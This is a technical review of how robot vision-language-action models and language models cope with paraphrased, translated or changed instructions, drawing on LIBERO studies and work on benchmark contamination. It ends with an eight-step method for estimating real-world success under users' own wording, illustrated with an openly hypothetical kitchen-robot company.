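About two-thirds of the model's average drop under rewording comes from LIBERO-Goal. The scores in the reworded column may be slightly too low, because Fei and colleagues dropped the altered tasks that most models solved. Even so, the model did no better with reworded instructions than with blank ones on LIBERO-Spatial, and only a little better on the long tasks. On LIBERO-Goal it scored 43 points higher with reworded instructions than with blank ones, so it did use a good deal of the information in unfamiliar wording there.

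In contrast to the other reports, Fei and colleagues write that removing the instruction caused a significant fall only on the long tasks, which they attribute to the need for more guidance over many steps. Fang and colleagues' figures point to LIBERO-Goal instead, as does *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026). Without language, the success rate of that study's policy fell from 95.8% to 9.2% on LIBERO-Goal and by at most 11.2 points on the other suites.

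Policies can also succeed without instructions on benchmarks other than LIBERO. On RoboTwin 2.0, where each scene identifies its task, removing the instructions from the compact policy raised success by about 2.7 points. *LangForce* (2026) trained a model without instructions that succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 RoboCasa tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that had them.

### Asking for another familiar task

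If language matters only where the scene leaves the goal open, the same robot should obey a changed instruction in one suite and ignore it in another. Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested this in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* They kept the starting positions, replaced the instruction with one for another task possible in the same scene, and checked the conditions for every task to see which task the robot had completed.

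On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT completed the newly named task in 97% of attempts and did equally well when the new instruction was paraphrased. Given gibberish, it defaulted to turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it. On LIBERO-Object, it completed the newly named task in 0% to 1% of attempts and the scene's usual task in 97% to 100%. A single version trained on all four suites behaved in much the same way, so the contrast between the two suites doesn't come from comparing differently trained models.

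π0.5 also obeyed 97% of the time on LIBERO-Goal, but on LIBERO-Object it was torn between the words and the scene. It did the named task in 28% of attempts, the usual one in 30%, and neither in 42%. Its training had evidently left the instruction with some influence even where the scene was enough. That influence has a cost, because π0.5 managed only 62% to 72% on LIBERO-Object with unreadable instructions, which did OpenVLA-OFT no harm.

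A scene that reveals the task allows a model to ignore the instruction but doesn't always make it do so, which counts against the explanation from scenes. Xie and Alanwar fine-tuned a model on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square in the corner of every training image, using a different colour for each task. The model could have relied on the colours alone, but it followed 92% of conflicting instructions, compared with 93% for a model trained without the squares. The researchers suggest that the model learned to use the instruction first and so had no need to learn the colours.

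Xie and Alanwar's robot obeyed 97% of changed instructions on LIBERO-Goal, while Zhou and colleagues' models succeeded at most 2% of the time on changed goals in the same suite. The results differ because Xie and Alanwar used instructions that the robot had practised in the same scene, whereas Zhou and colleagues recombined familiar objects and actions into tasks their models had never practised. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a model could put the bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but failed when told to do both in a single instruction.

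A robot may carry out a familiar instruction without responding to where the objects are. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes robots that follow the scene from robots in which the instruction only selects a familiar movement. The second kind of robot would pass Xie and Alanwar's test on LIBERO-Goal, because every object is where it was in training. When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects in that suite, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded and π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time.

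*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* introduced LIBERO-Gen, a 2026 benchmark that likewise separates familiar conditions from new combinations. The paper reports that some high-scoring models did not react to changes in meaning but failed after trivial changes to their surroundings. The best model, π0.5, succeeded in 64.0% of trials on new spatial combinations and only 21.2% on new task combinations.

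### Combining the two tests

A paraphrase test and a changed-goal test together distinguish four kinds of behaviour. The changed goals in this table are ones the robot could plausibly achieve in the scene.

| | Does the new task when the goal changes | Does not do the new task |
|---|---|---|
| **Success holds under paraphrase** | Uses the instruction and copes with new wording: OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal, with mild paraphrases | Acts on the scene alone: OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Object |
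| **Success falls under paraphrase** | Uses the instruction but depends on particular words: the same two models on LIBERO-Goal, when paraphrases rename the objects | Wording disturbs the movement without choosing the goal: π0 on LIBERO-Object |

A model can belong in more than one cell of the table. OpenVLA-OFT's column depends on the suite, and on LIBERO-Goal its row depends on the type of paraphrase. The example paraphrase that Zhou and colleagues print, "grab the salad dressing and set it in the basket", keeps the names of the objects. If their other paraphrases do too, that would explain why they found almost no drop in success on LIBERO-Goal while LIBERO-Para found large drops.

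π0 fits the bottom-right cell, which is surprising because rephrasing should not affect a robot that doesn't act on the meaning of the words. On LIBERO-Object, its success fell from 98.8% with the original instructions to 70.0% with Fei and colleagues' rewordings and 26.8% with no instruction. When Fang and colleagues named a different object, π0 never completed the new task and completed the old one in 45.0% of attempts. Familiar text seems to help it carry out the movement that the scene suggests, even though the text has little effect on which object it fetches. Training such a model on more paraphrases might close the gap between original and reworded instructions without making it more responsive to what people ask for.

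π0.5 on LIBERO-Object belongs near the border of the top row. Mild paraphrases cost it 2 points in Zhou and colleagues' test, and it did the newly named task about as often as the old one in Xie and Alanwar's.

### When language matters during a task

Translation is an extreme form of rewording because it keeps the goal but changes every word. Dong and colleagues found that translating instructions into the nine other languages lowered average success across the four suites by 32 to 46 points. On LIBERO-Goal, neither OpenVLA-OFT nor π0.5 exceeded 17% success in any of these languages, which is not much better than with no instruction.

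The text of the instruction somewhat affects even OpenVLA-OFT. On LIBERO-Object, instructions in French and Spanish did almost no harm, but Arabic lowered the success rate to 73.2% and Chinese to 76.0%. The model scores about 98% there with no instruction, so unfamiliar text can evidently lower success more than leaving the instruction out.

Dong and colleagues also asked at which moments the instruction matters. They compared the model's internal state under English and under each other language, step by step, and found that the differences clustered at certain steps, which were similar across languages. They then measured how strongly the next movement depended on the text and on the image:

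Language sensitivity of a step = average effect of a small change in the text / average effect of a small change in the image

Steps with a high ratio tended to be the ones where the languages diverged most. A robot carrying a bowl to the plate can rely on its cameras, but when it sets off it needs the instruction to identify which object to go to. The researchers examined 100 failures and found that the first irrecoverable mistake was in moving to the target in 53 cases and in grasping it in 18. These counts are somewhat biased towards early steps, because a robot that goes to the wrong place never reaches the later ones.

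Better evidence comes from correcting the model during the task. At chosen steps, the researchers shifted its internal state towards the states most like it in successful English runs. These are π0.5's average success rates over the nine languages:

| Steps corrected | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| Random steps | 65% |
| All steps | 81% |
| Language-sensitive steps only | 81% |

Correcting the language-sensitive steps did 16 points better than correcting the same number of random steps, and correcting the remaining steps as well added nothing. For OpenVLA-OFT, correcting the sensitive steps again did as well as correcting all steps, but correcting random steps was only about 5 points worse. How much language use is concentrated in a few steps therefore seems to depend on the model.

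## Why success comes to depend on particular words

Dong and colleagues showed that correcting a robot's internal state can restore much of the success lost to unfamiliar wording, but this does not explain how success came to depend on the wording. Researchers mostly attribute this dependence to one of three causes: fine-tuning on a single sentence per task, a fault between the part of the model that processes the instruction and the part that moves the arm, or test questions that leaked into the training data.

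### One sentence for every demonstration

Training adjusts a VLA's parameters until the movements it predicts from each image and instruction match the demonstrator's. If every demonstration of the stove task carries the instruction "turn on the stove", the model could learn that "stove" refers to the appliance and "turn on" to twisting its knob, or it could learn only that this string of text goes with these movements. Either way, it would predict the demonstrations equally well, so nothing in the training favours learning what the words mean.

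A model's training error doesn't show whether it can follow instructions worded in different ways. Kirouane and colleagues compared six versions of their robot model, which they had trained to take instructions in Greek as well as English. The versions' final training errors differed by only 1.4%, but their success rates with Greek instructions ranged from 9.2% to 66.6%. The version that followed Greek best had the highest training error.

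Li and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the instructions while keeping the demonstrations the same. On LIBERO-Spatial, the original OpenVLA succeeded in 85.6% of attempts with the canonical wording and 47.6% with a paraphrase, a gap of 38 points. After about an hour of further training on the same demonstrations with reworded instructions, its success rate was 2 points higher on paraphrases than on the canonical wording. A second copy, given the same extra training with the original instructions, still had a gap of 32 points. The varied instructions therefore closed the gap, since extra training alone barely reduced it. The result held in a repeat run and for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Goal.

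This is strong evidence that single-sentence training causes the problem in OpenVLA, but the same training does much less harm elsewhere. Kirouane and colleagues' model was trained on one English and one Greek sentence per task, with the same demonstrations for both. When a different language model produced a new Greek translation of the commands, success fell by 30.8, 24.8 and 14.4 points in three training runs. English rewordings lowered success by less than 5 points on average in the same three versions, even when they renamed more objects than the new Greek translation did.

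Rewording hurt performance about five times as much in one language as in the other, even though the fine-tuning was equally narrow in both. The model's knowledge from before fine-tuning probably explains much of this difference. The researchers suspect that the model represents Greek less richly, or that it struggles because its tokenizer splits Greek into 3.8 times as many pieces as English, many of them single letters. They couldn't separate the two explanations.

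The model also mixed up Greek sentences it had been trained on. When told in Greek to put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet, it put the bowl there eight times. The Greek command for the bowl differs only in the name of the object. In the one version the researchers examined this way, the robot completed some other task in 82% of Greek failures.

Fine-tuning on one sentence per task can make a model depend on that sentence, but how much varies with the model's earlier training and design. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) ran LIBERO-Para on models that had not trained on its paraphrases, and their success ranged from 51% to 82%.

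### Between the instruction and the movement

A model might understand a paraphrase and still fail to act on it. Yin and Zhang argue for this explanation in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They gave a model a paraphrase and recorded the movement it predicted. Then, with the same camera image, they gave it the canonical instruction for each of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks and checked which of the ten predicted movements was closest to the one for the paraphrase.

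| Model | Closest movement belonged to the right task | Distance under a wrong task's instruction, relative to a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.1% | 4.1 times |
| VLA-Adapter | 67.5% | 2.8 times |
| SmolVLA | 51.6% | 1.9 times |

Guessing would give 10%, so the paraphrases clearly conveyed something about the task. But this test compares predicted movements, which are the model's final output, so it doesn't show where in the model the rest of the meaning was lost. A movement can also resemble the right one more than any other and still miss the bowl, which is why SmolVLA completed only 4.5% of attempts on LIBERO-Para.

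To find where paraphrasing causes failures, the researchers studied VLA-Adapter, which has a language model (Qwen) and a separate part that produces movements. They ran the same episode with a canonical instruction and with a paraphrase. Just before the last block of the action part, they replaced Qwen's output for the paraphrase with its output for the canonical instruction. This raised success from 60% to 96%.

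Yin and Zhang conclude that the meaning of the paraphrase survived in Qwen and that the action part mishandled it. The swap doesn't show that the meaning survived, because the replacement came from the canonical instruction and would have supplied the right task even if Qwen had understood nothing of the paraphrase. The swap locates the trouble, because it nearly eliminated the failures without changing the camera images or the robot's state. SmolVLA and π0.5 had no comparable location. Replacing the output of any single layer corrected at most 10.5% of the difference in movement in SmolVLA and 31.3% in π0.5, compared with 96.8% in VLA-Adapter.

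A second intervention gives better evidence that the meaning survived. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, which can be pictured as points in a space with many dimensions. The researchers used eight of the ten tasks to find 32 directions in that space along which paraphrases consistently differed from canonical instructions. They then erased those directions from Qwen's output on the other two tasks. This added no information about the right task, yet the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 episodes instead of 11. Erasing 32 random directions left the movements as far off as before. Twenty episodes is a small sample and VLA-Adapter is only one model, but the result is hard to explain unless Qwen's output still contained the paraphrases' meaning, along with a shift caused by the wording.

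Part of the shift comes from processing words and images together. VLA-Adapter's success on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 61.6% when the researchers gave Qwen a fixed dummy image while the camera image still reached the action part by another route.

They then redesigned the models so that T5, a text-only language model, reads the instruction without seeing the image. They retrained the action part from scratch, using only the canonical sentence for each task. Success on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 70.9% for VLA-Adapter and from 4.5% to 49.1% for SmolVLA, so models can handle paraphrases much better even when trained on one sentence per task. π0.5 gained only 2 points, to 75.6%, so the fault that the redesign addresses can't account for most of its losses.

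Adding T5 to VLA-Adapter, with Qwen still reading the real instruction, left success at 47.3%. Giving Qwen a wrong instruction cut success to 5.1%, while giving T5 one cut it only to 44.0%. The model therefore relied little on T5, even though T5 was the steadier source of meaning. This would be expected from training only on canonical sentences, because both sources identify the task equally well there and training doesn't favor the one that would handle paraphrases better.

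The researchers also built ParaVLA, a small model that keeps language and vision separate until the last stage, and they describe its robustness to rewording as near-perfect. It succeeded 92% of the time with canonical instructions and 91% with one handwritten paraphrase per task, but only 72.5% on LIBERO-Para. The handwritten paraphrases mostly keep the objects' names, as in "switch the stove on", so they rarely test changes to those names, which lower success the most.

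Another way to avoid the problem is to keep the user's wording from reaching the controller that moves the arm. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a planner first converts each request into fixed descriptions of a skill and an object, and the controller receives only these. The planner still has to interpret every paraphrase, but it may be better at language than the controller.

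### Knowing the target without going to it

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of robot models that pick up the wrong object in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They changed the object named in the instruction, not the phrasing, so their results bear on paraphrase only indirectly. In LIBERO-Object scenes, four models went for the original target in 86.5% to 98.3% of attempts and for the newly named one in at most 13%. Two of the models behaved similarly on a physical robot.

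The researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one fact from a model's internal activations. In both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, probes identified the newly named target almost perfectly, so information about the name was still present in the model when the robot reached for the wrong object. But the probes used the model's representation of the instruction's words. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising the phrase "BBQ sauce", even if the model never connected it to the bottle on the table.

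Other measurements suggest that the connection was weak. In one example, when the instruction named BBQ sauce instead of tomato sauce, the words for the target still drew most of their visual information from the tomato sauce. Fine-tuning also changed the main patterns in how the models represented instructions. These patterns had depended on which object the instruction named, but after fine-tuning they depended more on which scene the robot was in.

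Jiang and colleagues say that none of this establishes what causes the failures. But the shift towards the scene fits the imitation account, since each LIBERO-Object scene appears in training with only one task. It suggests that fine-tuning can weaken the model's original link between a word and an object, which would make the model less able to handle a new word for the same object.

### Test questions seen in training

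Language models are rarely fine-tuned on ten fixed sentences, so people usually suspect instead that the benchmark's questions and answers were in the training data. If they were, a model may recall the answer when it sees the familiar text and fail when the text changes.

Navarro Carranza raises this possibility in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered about 600 ARC science questions, first in the original wording and then as reworded by the other model.

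| Model answering | ARC-Easy, original → paraphrase | ARC-Challenge, original → paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% → 84% | 89% → 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 84% → 74% | 75% → 69% |

The drops in success are consistent with memorisation, but Navarro Carranza did not check whether either model had trained on ARC. He also found that some paraphrases added or left out information, and some errors seemed to come from the strict answer format.

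Other researchers treat a difference in success between the original and a paraphrase as a sign of memorisation. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) assumes that a model which has the skill without having memorised the question will do equally well on both. Faghih and colleagues dispute this kind of reasoning because paraphrases in their tests often turned wrong answers into right ones, and losing access to a memorised text would not have that effect.

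*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on ten models for which three detection methods found no sign of training on five benchmarks. The researchers tested each model on the original and reworded questions, trained it on the original test questions, and tested it again. The table gives the share of questions on which the result changed between right and wrong, averaged over the models.

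| Benchmark | Changed by synonyms, before training on the test | Changed by training on the test, original wording | Changed by training on the test, synonym wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 9.4% | 13.0% | 9.8% |
| MMLU | 6.5% | 14.8% | 14.1% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 7.8% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| GSM8K | 13.6% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| RepliQA (invented people and events) | 3.6% | 40.3% | 31.2% |

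The first column of figures shows that synonyms alter results even for models with nothing to recall, so a fall under paraphrase does not prove memorisation, though faulty synonyms may cause some of those changes. The other two columns show that an unchanged score does not rule out memorisation. On MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, training on the original questions affected almost as many results on the reworded versions as on the originals. A paraphrase test would miss a model that had trained on MMLU's questions, because the model would keep nearly all of its advantage. RepliQA and ARC were the only benchmarks where rewording removed about a quarter of the effect.

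The leak can also happen in reverse, with the paraphrase in the training data and the original in the test. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained models on reworded test questions. In one arithmetic problem, ducks that "lay 16 eggs per day" became ducks that "produce 16 eggs each day". Accuracy on the original questions rose from 45.3% to 88.5% for Llama 2 7B on MMLU, and from 28.7% to 95.3% for Llama 2 13B on GSM8K. Developers commonly look for leaked questions by searching for long runs of matching words, but these searches missed the rewordings.

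The MMLU models were trained on the reworded questions 16 times, far more often than most web text appears in training. But reworded test questions do get into real training sets. Yang and colleagues found that CodeAlpaca, a set of programming examples written by GPT-3.5, contained rephrased versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's problems.

Even if a model has memorised a test question, this may not affect its score. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites earlier work in which models had memorised test items without using them to answer. A better check than paraphrase is to change the question so that the memorised answer becomes wrong. The model also needs to be compared with one known not to have seen the original, because the new question may simply be harder. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) does this with questions about images. When the researchers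 changed what the pictures and questions meant, models trained on the test lost up to 46%, while models that had not seen it stayed fairly stable.

### Asking the model in several ways at once

If each paraphrase pushed a robot off course in a different direction, combining several should cancel the errors. Li and colleagues tried this with OpenVLA, without retraining it. At every step, they gave the model several wordings of the instruction and carried out the proposed movement closest to all the others.

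| What OpenVLA received on LIBERO-Spatial | Success |
|---|---|
| Canonical wording | 85.6% |
| One paraphrase | 47.6% |
| Three paraphrases, most central movement | 53.2% |
| Three paraphrases, movement the model was most confident in | 57.6% |
| One paraphrase sampled four times, most central movement | 58.0% |
| Canonical wording and three paraphrases, most central movement | 68.8% |

The three-paraphrase vote did little better than a single paraphrase, and the difference could be chance. Sampling one paraphrase four times worked about as well as anything that left out the canonical wording. The reason is easiest to see for a plain average of K movements:

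Expected squared error = (average bias)² + random variance / K

Bias here is the error that a wording causes every time. Suppose all the paraphrases shift the gripper 3 cm to the left, and random variation has a standard deviation of 2 cm. One paraphrase gives a typical error of 3.6 cm (√(9 + 4)), and averaging over four gives 3.2 cm (√(9 + 1)). Averaging over more paraphrases reduces the random part but not the 3 cm bias.

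The paraphrases evidently shared much of their bias, which agrees with Yin and Zhang's finding that rewording shifts VLA-Adapter's internal state in similar directions across tasks. OpenVLA's confidence also did little to identify the sentence it had been trained on. When the canonical wording was one of the four wordings, the model's confidence was highest for it only 37% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

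Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, instead use a language model to write several versions of each instruction. They train the robot's model to minimise the average error across all of them, so the robot learns the same movements for each. They also apply a separate correction while the robot is acting. Like the one Fang and colleagues proposed, it exaggerates the difference between the output of the robot's model with the instruction and its output with a blank one.

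These are the success rates on LIBERO-Goal with and without the training on paraphrases, before any correction:

| Type of rewording | π0 without | π0 with | π0.5 without | π0.5 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple substitutions | 91.4% | 92.6% | 95.0% | 97.0% |
| Irrelevant remarks added | 55.8% | 83.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| Objects described by their use | 7.4% | 28.0% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| Steps or end state spelled out | 28.4% | 71.2% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
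| Other objects mentioned | 42.4% | 58.6% | 68.6% | 70.6% |

π0 improved enormously, while π0.5, which started much higher, barely changed on average. Neither copes with an instruction that calls a wine bottle a "sealed container typically used for pouring grape-based drinks" and describes the cabinet just as indirectly. Few people would ask for a bottle that way, but most would work out what it meant. Adding the correction raised π0.5's success to 79.0% when the instruction mentioned other objects and left it at 30.2% on these descriptions.

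Some of π0's gains from training on paraphrases may not reflect better understanding. The training raised its success rate across LIBERO from 8% to 53% when about four-fifths of the words in the instructions were masked, and also raised it when there was no instruction. No one could follow most of the masked instructions from the remaining words alone, so the model must have been getting more from the scene or from a few of those words.

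### Does training on paraphrases teach meaning?

Training on paraphrased instructions could teach a model what the words mean, or it could just give the model more strings to match. Developers already train this way routinely. *CoTinyVLA* (2026), for example, expands 40 LIBERO instructions into 800 and swaps in a random paraphrase 80% of the time during training.

Several results are evidence against pure string matching. Li and colleagues' retrained OpenVLA also handled phrasings withheld from its training. It still depended on the instruction as much as before, so it hadn't closed the gap by ignoring the words. Zhan and colleagues tested π0.5 on rewordings from a different language model, DeepSeek-R1. Its average success on the four harder types above fell from 70.7% to 63.3% without paraphrase training, but only from 70.3% to 69.4% with it.

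Other results suggest that training on varied phrasings teaches a model something narrower than meaning. When Kirouane and colleagues trained their robot model on seven Greek phrasings per task instead of one, a new translation lowered its success by 12.4, 11.2 and 13.4 points in three runs, about half the earlier average of 23.3. That is still more than twice the drop from rewording in English. The extra phrasings also lowered success with the trained English commands by 3.6 points. Watts and Cui found that training π0 on rephrased instructions had improved its success on natural requests by a relative 20%, but one-word edits could still change the result by up to 61 points.

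Sentences withheld from training are a weak test of understanding if they contain no new words for the objects. Li and colleagues' paraphrases keep every object's name, so their retrained model never encountered a stove called a "hob". CoTinyVLA's training set already includes "stovetop" and "cooktop", so success with those words could come either from understanding them or from having learned them in training.

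A more precise test would teach a synonym in one task and test it in another. Researchers could train the robot on "turn on the hob" and "put the bowl on the stove", then test it on "put the bowl on the hob". A second copy of the model, trained without the word "hob" anywhere, would measure what the model could already do with the word. If the second copy succeeded in 50% of attempts and the first in 90%, the first would have learned something about the word that it could use in a new sentence. If both succeeded in 50%, the first would have learned only another instruction for turning on the stove.

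The tester would also have to change the goal while keeping the new word, for instance by asking the robot to put the wine bottle on the hob instead of the bowl. If the robot still moved the bowl, it might have learned only to associate "hob" with a familiar movement.

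## How to estimate success under users' own wording

Training on varied instructions can raise a system's success rate, but its developer still has to measure how often it works when users phrase requests themselves. The eight steps below give an estimate. The example is a hypothetical company that sells a kitchen robot for 40 tasks, and all the robot's figures are invented.

### 1. State the claim, the users and the cost of a failure

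The claim a company wants to make determines whose wordings it needs to collect. Testing "the robot carries out 90% of new owners' first requests" requires a different set of requests than testing "the robot carries out 90% of requests from trained kitchen staff". The company should also decide what counts as success on each task and how many tries a user gets.

The consequences of a failure determine how high the success rate has to be. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of an agent with 90% accuracy, which may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. Testers should also record what a robot did in each failed attempt, because standing still wastes a minute, while turning on the wrong burner could start a fire.

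If the company writes all this down before testing, it can't later pick whichever statistic looks best. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends agreeing on the objectives and method in advance.

### 2. Collect wordings from people who have not seen the canonical one

Someone who has just read "turn on the stove" is likely to reuse those words. Watts and Cui avoided this by showing people videos of the tasks, but only 155 of the 392 usable phrases they collected were requests to a robot. The rest were addressed to an 8-year-old or an adult. A company estimating how often its robot will succeed in use should ask people only for requests to the robot.

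Suppose the company recruits 50 people, and each person watches videos of 20 of the 40 tasks and writes one request per video. That gives 1,000 requests, or 25 per task. If several people write the same request, the company should keep all the copies, because they show how common that wording is.

Because a video doesn't work for most questions to a chatbot, researchers can instead give people a situation, such as finding a mistake on a payslip, and ask what they would type.

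Usage logs contain real requests in their real proportions, which is why RealSWE uses them to study coding agents. The main weakness of logs is that researchers have to infer what each user wanted. Logs can also make a system look better than it is, because people whose wordings failed may have reworded their requests or stopped using the product. Analysing only each user's first request for a task removes the rewordings, but people who left are still underrepresented.

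Paraphrases written by a language model are much cheaper, but the company should compare them with people's requests before relying on them. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may do better on machine-written paraphrases partly because they favour text that models generate. If people's requests are available for only some tasks, they can still be used to correct the estimate for all of them:

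Corrected estimate = success with model-written wordings on all tasks + (success with people's wordings − success with model-written wordings, on the tasks that have both)

If the robot succeeds on 80% of model-written wordings overall, and on the shared tasks it succeeds on 79% of model-written wordings and 74% of people's, the corrected estimate is 75%. The correction will be imprecise if there are few shared tasks.

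### 3. Check that the meaning is kept

Raters need a more specific question than whether two sentences mean the same. In LIBERO-Para, Kim and colleagues asked whether the new instruction would lead to the same successful behaviour in the scene. For text questions, Romanou and colleagues accepted a rewording if it left the expected answer unchanged and removed nothing needed to reach it. They had a language model check samples of every kind of change, and three experts check the kinds most likely to damage the meaning, such as typos and deleted words.

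Small changes can make an instruction ambiguous. In *PromptSuite* (Habba, Dahan and colleagues, 2025), two people checked 100 model-written paraphrases of instructions and accepted 96%. One that they rejected replaced "sentiment" with "emotional tone". A review can criticise a product in a calm tone, so the two instructions might call for different answers.

The company should discard ambiguous paraphrases written by a language model, because a failure might be due to the wording rather than the robot. It should keep ambiguous requests written by users, because users will write others like them. The video shows what the user wanted, so testers can still tell whether the robot did it.

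Suppose raters label 60 of the 1,000 requests ambiguous. The robot succeeds on 24 of those and on 676 of the other 940. Its success rate is 70% on all requests and 72% on the clear ones, and the company should report both. If the robot can ask questions, asking what the user means and then doing the right thing should count as a success.

Watts and Cui used a different rule when they compared pairs of similar phrasings. They removed a comparison if the ambiguous phrasing did worse, but kept it if the ambiguous phrasing did better. That makes sense for showing that wording matters, because ambiguity can't explain why a phrasing did better. But the same rule would inflate an estimate of success on users' requests, because it would remove failures on ambiguous requests and keep successes.

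### 4. Spread attempts over many wordings

The company can run 1,000 attempts for its main estimate. It should try each of the 1,000 requests once rather than a few requests many times, because differences between wordings usually add more uncertainty than chance differences between attempts.

The wordings should also cover many tasks. Habba and colleagues built PromptSuite, software that generates variations of a prompt's instruction, format, worked examples and content. They tested it on 50 questions from each benchmark, with up to 25 variations per question. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond ranged from 20% to 50% across the variations. But with only 50 questions, accuracy would vary widely by chance even if no variation were better than another overall. If every answer independently had a 35% chance of being right, the best and worst of 25 variations would typically be about 26 percentage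 points apart. Using more questions would show whether some variations really are worse.

### 5. Add repeats and changed-goal tests as controls

One attempt per request is enough to estimate the average success rate, but not how much of the variation is due to chance. To estimate that, the company can repeat 200 of the requests under identical conditions and measure the share of outcomes that change. Half of that share is the chance variance. For example, with a 70% success rate, the total variance of single attempts is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If 16% of the repeated outcomes change, chance accounts for 0.08 of this variance, and differences between tasks and wordings account for the remaining 0.13.

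Researchers at Princeton University run each task five times because two agents with the same accuracy can fail differently. One may always fail on the same tasks, which its developer can then work on, while the other fails unpredictably.

The company should also run the canonical instructions in the same scenes to measure how much the headline score overstates success. In further attempts, it should ask for a different task in each scene, since a robot that ignores instructions would also do well on reworded ones. It should report these controls separately and leave them out of the 70%.

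### 6. Mark answers by meaning and report format failures separately

A simulator can check whether the stove is on, but written answers usually need a judge. The International Network recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, and comparing an LLM judge's verdicts with human verdicts on a representative sample. For a wording test, that sample should include replies to both canonical and user wordings, to check whether the judge is equally accurate on both.

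If a chatbot answers 82% of requests correctly but only 75% both correctly and in the format that software needs, the developer should report both figures.

Errors in the answer key can affect some measures more than they affect accuracy. Researchers at Princeton University found this in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, where an agent that confidently and correctly solved a task could look overconfident because the key was wrong. When they used only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent's measured ability to predict its own success improved.

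### 7. Weight by frequency and give an interval

If the requests are a random sample of what users say, their plain average already reflects how common each wording is. A test that contains wordings in other proportions needs weights. LIBERO-Para has about 100 paraphrases of most types, regardless of how often people use them. Averaged over the seven models, success was 82.7% when the request stayed direct, 48.1% for questions such as "Is the stove heating up?" and 48.4% for hints such as "The stove is still off". If a share q of users' requests are questions or hints and the rest are direct:

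Estimated success = (1 − q) × 82.7% + q × 48%

The estimate is about 76% with q = 20% and about 65% with q = 50%. The same models average 95% on the canonical wordings.

The share q also has to come from data. If 20 of 100 sampled requests are questions or hints, the 95% margin of error on q is about 8 points, which changes the estimated success rate by less than 3 points either way. Many requests are neither direct commands nor hints, which is a more serious problem than sampling error. Success was 64.2% for polite forms such as "Could you turn on the stove?" If 50% of requests are direct, 40% are polite and 10% are questions or hints, the estimated success rate is 72%.

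These averages also assume that users rename the object in about half of their requests, as LIBERO-Para's paraphrases do. Kim and colleagues' examples put success at about 71% for direct requests that rename the object and about 32% for questions and hints that do. The averages then imply the figures for requests that keep the name:

| Request | Object name kept | Object renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 94% | 71% |
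| Question or hint | 64% | 32% |

If 20% of requests are questions or hints, and 10% of each kind rename the object, the estimate is about 86% instead of 76%. The weights can therefore matter as much as the robot's measured success rates, and a developer should publish both so that others can substitute their own weights.

The margin of error depends on which kind of accuracy the company claims. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces statistical guidance from February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the broader population of similar questions. The second has a wider interval because a different set of questions would have given a different result. Some pairs of language models differ significantly on the first measure but not the second.

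The same applies to the robot's 40 tasks. Suppose its success rates on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 25 points. If the company claims only that the robot succeeds on 70% of requests for these 40 tasks, the 95% margin is about 2.4 points, which covers the choice of requests and chance. If it claims 70% for kitchen tasks in general, the 40 tasks are a sample too:

Margin = 2.02 × 25 / √40 ≈ 8 points

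2.02 is the usual multiplier for a 95% interval based on 40 values. Each task's success rate already includes the effects of the 25 requests and of chance, so the formula doesn't need separate terms for them. The formula assumes that the 40 tasks resemble a random sample of kitchen tasks.

Both margins may be too small, because each person wrote 20 requests and somebody who likes hints will probably use them for many tasks. Analysts can allow for this with a bootstrap, in which they repeatedly draw people and tasks at random from the data, with replacement, and recalculate the average each time. The middle 95% of those averages gives the interval.

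Watts and Cui counted each phrase once in their significance tests, however many times the robot attempted it, so that extra attempts wouldn't make the sample of wordings look larger. But their 363 phrases came from only 37 survey responses and 12 tasks, so results for new people or new tasks are less certain than a sample of 363 suggests.

### 8. Keep the wordings hidden and renew them

Once the company publishes its 1,000 requests, developers can train on them. A high score may then mean only that the robot has learned 25 phrasings of each task instead of one. Kim and colleagues chose not to test whether training on model-written paraphrases would help, because those paraphrases might overlap with the ones in their benchmark.

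The International Network notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk. It also recommends separate data for improving prompts and for measuring the final result, with 20% to 30% reserved for the final result as a starting point. Wordings should be split by person, so that one person's habits don't appear in both parts. An outside organisation could also hold the hidden requests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme of independent evaluations on blind datasets, and the same approach could work for wordings.

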